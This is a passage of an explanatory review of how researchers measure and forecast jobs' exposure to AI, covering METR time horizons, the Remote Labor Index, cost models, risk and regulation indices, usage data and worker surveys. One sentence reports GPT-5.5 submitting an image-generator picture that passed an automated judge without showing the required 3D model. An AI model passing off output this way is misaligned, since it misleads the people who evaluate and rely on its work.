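Keeping an old task list avoids this problem, which is partly why Dominski and colleagues chose a list from before generative AI. But an old list becomes less accurate as the job changes. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar difficulty when shoppers start buying different things, and they often link the two series by pricing both the old and new baskets for one period. Exposure researchers could likewise have the same raters score both task lists whenever O*NET changes.

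Henseke and colleagues applied the same AI ratings to British surveys from 2017 and 2023–24, so only changes in the work could affect the exposure scores. Workers in the surveys had reported how important each activity was in their job. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points, almost entirely because more people were working in exposed occupations; the activities within those occupations had hardly changed.

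## 2025 and 2026: forecasting exposure from capability trends

Rescoring tasks shows what AI can do when they are rated, but someone planning a retraining programme needs to know what it will be able to do in several years. Forecasters can estimate this by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend. Felten and colleagues' first index also relied on rates of progress, but many forecasters now use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

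### From a fixed score to a chance of success

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers calculate it by recording how long human experts take to complete various tasks, from a few seconds to many hours, and then estimating how the model's chance of success depends on that length.

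An exposure index could use this curve in place of fixed task scores. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^s)

L is the time a skilled person needs for the task, H is the model's horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If L equals H, the chance is 50% whatever the value of s. The horizon grows at a steady rate:

H after m months = H today × 2^(m / d)

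Here d is the doubling time in months. An occupation's exposure is then the usual weighted sum, except that it now changes with time:

exposure after m months = sum over tasks of (time share × chance of success after m months)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. A model has even odds of completing a 100-hour task when its horizon reaches 100 hours. At the current rate, that would take log₂(100/27) = 1.89 doublings, or about seven months (1.89 × 3.6 = 6.8). With a doubling time of seven months, it would take about 13 months.

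A doubling time of seven months roughly matches the older pace. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth a year. The assumed pace matters more for longer tasks. It would take 19 months at the fast pace, or 37 at the slow one, for AI to have an even chance of completing a 1,000-hour task.

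The formula also needs a value for s. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over an hour at 80%. Those two points imply an s of about 0.53. Suppose a market analyst spends half the week on two-hour tasks, 30% of it on 20-hour tasks and 20% on 100-hour projects. If newer models have the same s, the forecast looks like this:

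| Task length | Share of time | Chance of success today | In a year, doubling every 7 months | In a year, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 54% | 69% | 80% |
| 100 hours | 20% | 33% | 48% | 63% |
| **Exposure** | | **0.63** | **0.74** | **0.83** |

This definition of exposure is stricter than the 2023 rubric's because the AI has to finish the task, rather than only halve the time the task takes.

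Applying the formula to the whole economy would require knowing how long each of O*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks takes, which the database doesn't record. Estimates of weekly hours can't replace this information, because someone may spend ten hours a week answering emails that take three minutes each, and the formula uses the time per email.

### What the horizon was measured on

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. AI developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, but this training is harder when success is vague or takes months to show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing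 METR's chart as if it showed that AI would soon replace knowledge workers in general.

METR's November update added work that requires more judgement, and the models did much worse on it. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so judgement may be following the same trend as more easily scored work, with a delay.

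The formula does not work for physical tasks because it uses only a task's length. Carrying the post around an office takes about ten minutes, so the formula would give a model with a 27-hour horizon a 94% chance of doing it. A forecast therefore needs a separate horizon for each kind of work, and the horizon for physical tasks should be based on the much slower progress of robots.

There is little data for estimating so many horizons. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, matched 29 benchmarks to tasks in O*NET. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations but 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

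### Even odds and reliable work

A system that fails at half of its 100-hour projects is of limited use to an employer who can't easily tell which ones failed. Raising the required success rate changes the forecast substantially. This table again uses an s of 0.53.

| Chance of success on a 100-hour task | Horizon needed | Wait, doubling every 3.6 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
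| 50% | 100 hours | 7 months | 13 months |
| 80% | 1,400 hours | 20 months | 40 months |
| 99% | 580,000 hours | 52 months | 101 months |

The last row requires a horizon of nearly 300 working years. Nobody can test a model on tasks that long, so the row mainly shows how far the formula must be extrapolated to describe dependable work.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR treats the human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few people and others are guesses for tasks that no tester finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At the fast pace, AI would then reach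 a 50% chance of completing a 100-hour task in anywhere from two and a half to eleven months.

Records of real work suggest a larger error, with METR-style horizons being too long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast pace. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from another capability index instead of using METR's measurements. The gap also grew between June and October 2026, which is more worrying for forecasters because a constant lag would be easy to correct for.

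### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid people to do. Lund and colleagues contrast it with exposure scores because it measures what AI systems can do, whereas exposure scores rely on raters' estimates. The projects come from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out physical labour, work that needs direct contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

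The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

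*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from Anthropic's own comparison. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Some of the earlier increase came from better test conditions. At launch, each attempt had a budget of $30. By July, this had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work until the first agent had fixed it or the money ran out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These changes bring the test closer to how people use the models, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

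The time-horizon formula predicted these results poorly. It gave Opus 4.6, with its 14.5-hour horizon, a 53% chance of completing a project of median length, but the model's success rate across the index was 4%. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the formula gives 61%, while the best model in November reached 41%. The formula was therefore far too optimistic at first and then underestimated the improvement, predicting a rise of eight percentage points when the actual rate rose by 37.

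The Center for AI Safety found out why when it grouped the projects by how long they had taken people. The success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or testing a real-time video game, which a professional can do quickly. A success rate that doesn't depend on length means that s is 0 in the formula, which then gives every task a 50% chance of success whatever the horizon is.

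A forecaster could extend the automation rate, but the result depends on the curve chosen. Hinchcliffe notes that the rate has doubled about every three months. Another doubling would take it to 83%, and a second is impossible because the rate can't exceed 100%. Extending the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, is more sensible because they have no upper limit. They rose from about 1 to 39 at launch to about 7 to 10 a year later, and at that pace the automation rate would reach 90% in another nine or ten months. This forecast still implies very fast progress, and it relies on one benchmark and, for the latest jump, one company's model.

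### Why other tests give such different numbers

OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the labour market. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Human raters compare the AI's work with a professional's. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that the leading model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, close to parity with professionals. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that year was 2.5%.

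Windfall Trust suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions explain much of the difference. Freelance clients' briefs often leave things out, so freelancers also have to work out what the client wants. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also involve more drawings, videos and 3D models. An index builder who based task scores on GDPval would have rated about half of professional work feasible for AI in 2025, but almost none if they had used the Remote Labor Index.

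Using AI to grade the work would add another source of error. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It gave the newer GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, but human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom pictures came from an image generator and did not show the 3D model it was supposed to depict, which a judge could notice only by opening the project file. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, much as language models that rate exposure agree better on rankings than on levels.

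Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI's performance on thousands of text-based job tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Extrapolating the odds of success from those two rates gives about 91%, which is within that range.

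Here the horizon formula errs in the opposite direction, underestimating AI's success. METR estimated a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of spring 2024, which implies a 16% chance of success on a 90-minute task. Workers found a success rate nearly four times as high. One reason is that Mertens and colleagues counted work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success. The share of tasks that AI does as well as an average worker must be lower.

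The title refers to two ways in which AI might improve. In a crashing wave, AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, and the people who do them get little warning. In a rising tide, it gradually gets better at many tasks. Mertens and colleagues found mostly rising tides. METR's curve is also less abrupt than its doubling time suggests. With an s of 0.53, AI's chance of succeeding at a task takes 27 months to rise from 20% to 80%, even at the fast pace.

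Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work by the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the marking scheme on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A piece of work can satisfy two thirds of the criteria and still need a person to finish it, so AI may be saving a lot of time on jobs that it can't yet take over.

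### Forecasting by kind of task

If task length is a poor guide to difficulty outside software, forecasters need another way to tell which tasks AI will master first. One candidate is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. A common explanation is that our ancestors had a very long time to evolve the ability to see and move well, so nearly everyone does both without effort. Mathematics is recent, so most people find it hard and some are far better at it than others.

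Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this into four questions about each O*NET task:

- **Performance variance.** Do people differ greatly in how well they do it? If so, evolution has probably not optimised it, and a machine can catch up more easily.
- **Data abundance.** Is there a lot of digital material to train an AI on?
- **Tacit knowledge.** Does it need intuition or experience that people can't put into words? If so, it is harder to automate.
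- **Algorithmic gap.** Does the brain still have a built-in advantage, as it does in handling objects?

Three language models answered each of the four questions on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate. An occupation's exposure is the average of these answers across its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, debugging a program would score 1.75 if its answers were 2, 2, 1 and 2, and repairing a power line would score 0.25 if its answers were 0, 0, 1 and 0.

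Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the highest-scoring occupations, and riggers and power-line installers were among the lowest.

Schaal aimed to create an index that stays valid as AI advances, so the index describes tasks rather than current models. As a result, its scores don't include dates: they can indicate that AI will reach graphic designers before riggers, but not whether the gap will be two years or thirty.

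Ege Erdil, whose 2024 theory underlies the index, expected early automation of software engineering, scientific research, art that needs no physical skill, and management. The evidence since then most clearly supports the prediction about software engineering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. It also reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which fits the prediction about research. However, METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

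The evidence on art is mixed. Logos and advertising images were among the few early successes on the Remote Labor Index, but in July the Center for AI Safety judged that Fable 5's ring design, animated advertisement and floor plan all fell short of finished work. There is little evidence either way on management, because the main benchmarks leave out dealing with clients and colleagues. Erdil's list looks more accurate than Frey and Osborne's expectation that creative work would be the last to be automated.

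That success is weaker evidence for Schaal's index than it seems. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores, so the two share about half of their variation, and both would have put programmers above roofers. The three models also rated the tasks in 2025, when AI was already good at programming. Their instructions gave debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, which Schaal admits may have raised the scores of software jobs. A real test would look at jobs that the two indices rate differently.

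### Trends, and the last tasks in a job

People who extrapolate trends can point out that sceptics have repeatedly mistaken a low score for a lasting limit. An automation rate of 2.5% looked like evidence that AI was nowhere near doing freelance work, but about a year later the best model scored above 40%. METR's trend has sped up, though many expected it to slow down. Using an index that ignores such trends amounts to forecasting that nothing will change, which has been the least accurate forecast available.

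The opposing view is that progress is uneven and the last tasks left are the hardest, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a job has ten tasks and AI has a 90% chance of doing each of them properly. The job's exposure is 0.9, but if failures are independent, AI has only a 35% chance of completing all ten without help. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99% on every task. By the horizon formula, going from 90% to 99% takes another two years at the fast pace and almost four at the slow one.

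This argument is strong against forecasts that whole occupations will vanish on a particular date, but it offers workers less reassurance, because an employer can cut jobs before AI can do every task. If AI does nine of the ten tasks well, the firm can give the tenth to fewer people, or stop doing it, as shops with self-service tills did. The calculations also assume that AI improves at the hard tasks along the same curve as at the others. Its performance on them could improve more slowly, or it could jump, as it did on the freelance projects in 2026.

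The best way to use capability trends at present is probably to forecast exposure separately for each kind of work, using a range of doubling times and a stated standard of quality, and to check the forecasts against tests on real work every few months.

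## 2024 to 2026: adding cost, deployment limits and actual use

Even a correct forecast of AI's capabilities does not show what firms will use it for. The system may cost more than the worker, the job may also require physical work, the law may require a human signature, or nobody may have tried using AI for the job yet. Since 2024, several research groups have accounted for these obstacles in exposure scores or measured use directly.

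### The price of automating a task

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added cost for one kind of AI, computer vision, which interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They then asked people who knew each task how accurate the work had to be, because the cost of data and training rises steeply with accuracy. In their model, a firm automates an exposed task if it passes a break-even rule:

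cost of building, maintaining and running the system for five years < cost of the labour it replaces over those five years

The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year in wages. In the model, engineers charge $1,765,000 to build a vision system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million before any spending on data or computing. One baker's checking costs about $19,000 over the same period, including benefits, so a firm would need roughly 150 bakers to break even.

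Most firms are in the bakery's position. At the prices of the time, 36% of US jobs had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. Measured by pay, 23% of the work exposed to computer vision was worth automating. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the figure would rise to 49%. Sharing systems between firms would make more difference, raising the figure to 88% if a single system could do a task for every employer in the country.

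Under this rule, more of the exposed vision work becomes worth automating as systems get cheaper. The share would reach half by 2026 if the cost of systems halved every year, but would still be below half in 2042 if the cost fell by 10% a year.

Svanberg and colleagues also repeated Frank and colleagues' test on unemployment benefits. Their two vision scores together explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020, about as much as Arntz and colleagues' score. This result is weak support for the cost model, because the scores use prices from after the period and, according to a study Svanberg and colleagues cite, fewer than 6% of firms were using AI-related technology. The scores probably reflect some other feature of jobs that involve a lot of visual work.

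### What has changed since

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a firm automates a task completely or not at all. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI system should be and leaves the rest of the work to people.

Suppose a factory would spend $200,000 on labour to inspect parts over the life of an automated inspection system. A $50,000 system that could handle 80% of the inspections would save $160,000 in labour, for a net gain of $110,000. A $1 million system that could handle 99% would save $198,000, for a net loss of about $800,000. The factory would therefore automate most of the task with the cheaper system and keep some inspectors.

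Li and colleagues estimate that it makes sense for individual firms to automate work accounting for about 11% of the pay for exposed vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. This estimate and the earlier 23% come from different models, and a partly automated task presumably saves only part of its pay, so the drop does not mean that AI became less useful.

They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, but this depends on whether firms share the cost of the system. If a hundred factories share the cost in the example, the better system costs each $10,000 and becomes the more profitable choice. In Li and colleagues' own results for shared services, firms that adopt AI typically automate most of the task.

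Firms now get much of their AI in this shared form, as general-purpose models that many customers pay to use. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they expected progress to slow. Progress has not slowed, so the 23% is probably too low for today's AI. Their other reason, that firms keep much of the necessary data to themselves, still partly holds. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, which is hard for a model that has never seen the parts.

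Cheap AI would not settle the bakery's decision either. Each baker spends about two and a half hours a week checking ingredients, probably a few minutes at a time. The bakery saves money only if it can turn those minutes into shorter shifts or more bread. (Robots are harder to share than software, since each one can only be in one place.)

### Physical and legal limits

A task can be feasible for AI in theory and cheap to automate but still require physical work or a licence. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) argue in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* that exposure scores disagree because they combine several obstacles in one number. They instead rate each task on three separate scales from 0 to 4.

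| Scale | Level 0 | Level 4 | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (C) | What to do is obvious | The worker creates new methods or knowledge | Fast |
| Deployment difficulty (D) | All of the work is on a computer | Sensing, moving and handling objects under time pressure | Medium |
| Regulation (R) | No institutional barrier | The task requires a human moral agent | Slow, over years or decades |

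Three language models rated 23,850 combinations of tasks and activities. Splitting tasks into activities helps with jobs such as repairing a heating system. The diagnosis takes judgement but no handling (C2, D0), while the repair follows a procedure but requires working by hand in awkward places (C1, D3).

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga assumed that AI could handle level 2 on the cognitive scale, which covers judgement in context but not specialist expertise. Under that assumption, 40.2% of US working time, weighted by its economic value, goes to tasks that AI could speed up and that face no physical or regulatory barrier. Professional standards block another 11.5%, statutory regulation blocks 8.0%, and the need for a human moral agent blocks 0.1%.

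Researchers can easily update the index by raising AI's level on one scale, without rating the tasks again. The cognitive level already looks too low. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga noted that AI's results on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, were consistent with level 3. The best models had solved under 2% of its problems in November 2024, but by March 2026 they solved 50% of the easier ones and 38% of the research-level ones. However, answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check, so AI may take longer to reach level 3 in fields such as medicine.

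*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) focuses on the consequences of AI mistakes. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities for how capable AI is of doing them, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could cause, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) through 4 (serious litigation) to 5 (injury or death). A fixed table converted the two ratings into an automation score.

| AI's capability | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
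|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the score of its least automatable activity. If AI can safely do four of a task's five activities but could kill someone doing the fifth, the task scores 0, whereas averaging the activities would give 0.8. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 41 of 923 occupations reach 0.6. Data scientists (0.71) and editors (0.70) score highest, while dishwashers and oral surgeons score 0.

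Gao and Huang tested more and less cautious versions of the table and got nearly the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.98. They did not vary the risk ratings in this check, and those ratings are less reliable. On 34 activities where the four models disagreed about the risk, experts in law and management rated it 2.86 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. Gao and Huang kept the models' ratings, arguing that the table already penalises risk.

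The zero for risk 5 is also too strict as a general rule. Driving errors can kill, yet Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that the self-driving taxi company Waymo provides more than 450,000 paid rides a week. Potential harm can delay automation for years without preventing it, especially if machines eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

### One legal brief, two schemes

Drafting a legal brief shows how the two schemes differ. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate it C3 and D0, meaning it needs specialist expertise but no physical work. If it is also subject to professional standards, it is at level 2 on the regulation scale. Gao and Huang give a binding contract as an example of risk 4, and a brief plausibly belongs there too, since a bad one could lose the case.

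| Situation | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Gao and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks specialist expertise (C2, capability 2) | Not exposed because of complexity and professional standards | 0.3 |
| AI gains specialist expertise (C3, capability 3) | Not exposed because of professional standards alone | 0.3 |
| Professional bodies also relax their standards, and errors become less costly (risk 3) | Exposed | 0.7 |

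When AI gains expertise, the three-scale scheme reflects the progress and shows which obstacle remains, while Gao and Huang's score stays at 0.3. The three scales are therefore more useful for tracking exposure over time.

The schemes also measure different things. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga assess whether AI could halve the time a lawyer spends on the brief, while Gao and Huang assess whether AI could take over the work without the lawyer. If checking AI drafts takes lawyers half as long as writing their own, a firm may need fewer lawyers, even though the law still requires one to sign. Gao and Huang's score is therefore more useful for judging whether the occupation will survive than for judging how many people it will employ.

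### How observed exposure works

Both schemes still rely on language models' opinions about what stops firms from using AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic instead looked at what people use its model for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call the result observed exposure. They calculate it in four steps:

1. They take the tasks that the 2023 scores rated as feasible for a language model, alone or with added software.
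2. They count a task as covered if Claude's records from August and November 2025 contain enough work-related use of it.
3. They give full weight to automated use, where Claude does the task, and half weight to augmentative use, where a person works on it together with Claude.
4. They average the results over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

In simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over covered tasks of time share × (automated share of use + 0.5 × augmentative share of use)

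In the office job with an exposure of 0.65, drafting fills half the week. If people use Claude for drafting and 40% of that use is automated, drafting contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35. If the records contain no use of Claude for the monthly report, the report adds nothing, and the job's observed exposure is 0.35.

Automated use counts for more because Massenkoff and McCrory expect it to predict effects on jobs better. A company whose software sends customers' questions straight to Claude may need fewer people to answer them, while a lawyer who asks Claude to improve a paragraph is still doing the work. Faster work can also reduce the number of jobs, for example if eight people can now do the drafting that took ten. Massenkoff and McCrory chose the weight of one half by judgement rather than estimating it. They report that other reasonable choices produce almost the same ranking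 of occupations, but the choice still affects how high the scores are.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero.

### 94% and 33%

In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could theoretically speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure is 33%. In the 2023 scores, authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed, but the records of Claude's use contained no examples of it. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to the limits of current models, legal constraints, the need for special software, and the time people need to check the results.

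Part of the gap comes from the formula, which would give an occupation a score of only 50% if everyone in it used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it. The measure also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot. The gap therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the possible work is still done without AI.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga suggest that physical and regulatory barriers help explain the gap. Physical barriers can't explain much of it in computing, because in their ratings 84% of the tasks in these jobs are within AI's cognitive abilities and need no physical work. Slow adoption, the half weight and the use of other companies' models are more likely explanations.

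### Unemployment and young workers' hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with no exposure. After ChatGPT's release, the unemployment rate rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also found no clear effect when they moved the cut-off for high exposure from the median to the 95th percentile, looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, or replaced the survey with records of unemployment insurance claims.

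The test would detect a large shock. If every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, unemployment in the top quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. The test would also detect a white-collar recession that doubled the top quarter's rate to 6%. By their rough estimate, it can detect a difference of about one percentage point, so a smaller rise could have gone unnoticed.

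The rate at which young people were hired did change. From 2024, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 starting a job in the most exposed occupations each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share starting one in unexposed occupations held steady at 2%. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring of young workers into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such decline.

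Hiring can fall without raising unemployment. Many young people looking for their first job have no previous occupation that the survey can record, and others give up looking. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school, and that surveys often record job changes wrongly. Payroll data updated by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also show falling employment among some groups of young workers.

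The exposed and unexposed workers are very different, which makes any result harder to interpret. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average before ChatGPT's release, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could affect one group and not the other.

The test also can't show how well observed exposure forecasts job loss, because the usage data come from late 2025 and most of the employment data are older. As a partial check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the 2023 scores alone had no such relationship. This shows only a slight agreement with the Bureau's projections, which could also be wrong.

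### What workers report

A survey can show who uses AI without relying on one company's customers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

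Bick and colleagues compared the answers with several exposure scores, including those from Felten and colleagues, Webb, and Eloundou and colleagues. Depending on the score, exposure explained 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks. The best scores are therefore a reasonable guide to where people use AI, although the worst are nearly useless.

The errors in predicting AI use from exposure follow a pattern, according to the researchers' own summary, Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI at work, although their exposure predicts 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably limit their use. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use it, roughly double the predicted rate. These teachers do much of their work face to face, but they also plan and write, and they have some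 freedom to choose how they do it.

Taking risk into account does not necessarily correct such errors. Gao and Huang give receptionists a score of 0.64, one of their fifteen highest, but only 7.6% of receptionists in the survey use AI. Both figures could be right, because a firm can replace its receptionist with an automated system that the receptionist never uses, and a survey of workers can miss this kind of automation.

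In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but a majority use it in only 40%. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by a majority of workers. Occupation is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone uses AI. Experience seems to matter more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If so, use could keep growing for some time even without better models.

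### Why chat logs credit the wrong jobs

Bick and colleagues also compared their results with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The Copilot data come from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The four sources differed on which tasks people use AI for, and no two had a correlation above 0.4.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers assign conversations to tasks. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to tidy up a patient report. The conversation may not show that the user is a nurse, so an automatic classifier is likely to label it "edit written materials or documents". O*NET lists that activity for editors but not for nurses, for whom editing is just part of writing reports, so the conversation is counted as AI use by editors.

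This happens often. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labeled as editing, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat records but 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures such as Massenkoff and McCrory's are probably inaccurate for comparing occupations. Chat records are better for finding out what people use AI for in general, such as writing or programming.

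Survey respondents may misremember or hide their AI use, and a worker who uses AI once a week for a task counts the same as one who uses it all day. The survey covers about 14,000 people across hundreds of occupations, so its figures for small occupations are imprecise.

### The British index

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, tested their exposure index on individual workers using the British Skills and Employment Survey of 2023–24, which asked people what their jobs involved and whether they used AI. Two people with the same job title can therefore have different scores.

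A worker who scored one standard deviation higher on the index was 12 percentage points more likely to use AI. Older indices such as Felten's and Webb's did not add statistically significant predictive power once the new index was included. This suggests that exposure scores perform poorly partly because they treat everyone in an occupation alike, as Arntz and colleagues had argued about Frey and Osborne. The comparison favours the new index, though, because its task information comes from the same survey as the reports of AI use, while the older indices rely on American job descriptions.

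Henseke and colleagues also found that more exposed work still paid better in 2023–24, but the premium was about 12% smaller than in 2017. By the second quarter of 2025, job advertisements were 5.5% lower than they would have been if exposed occupations had kept their pre-ChatGPT hiring pattern. They see this as early evidence that AI is displacing workers. The smaller pay premium is weak evidence of that, since most of the period came before ChatGPT and included the pandemic. The shortfall in job advertisements fits the timing better, but it could also reflect a general slowdown in office hiring.

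### Current use or future capability?

Scores based on usage data reflect adoption, and companies can update the data every few months. But any one company's data cover only its own customers. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the version for businesses. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

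Yin and Ogut adjusted for this by dividing each occupation's score by how overrepresented the occupation was on the platform, which shrank the link Massenkoff and McCrory had found between the scores and projected job growth by 45%. Switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of an estimated effect on employment, even though the company, the model family and the rating method stayed the same.

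The adjustment may overcorrect. Programmers are overrepresented partly because Anthropic attracts them as customers, but also because AI helps them more than it helps cooks. Dividing by their share of conversations also removes some of that real difference in how much AI helps. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

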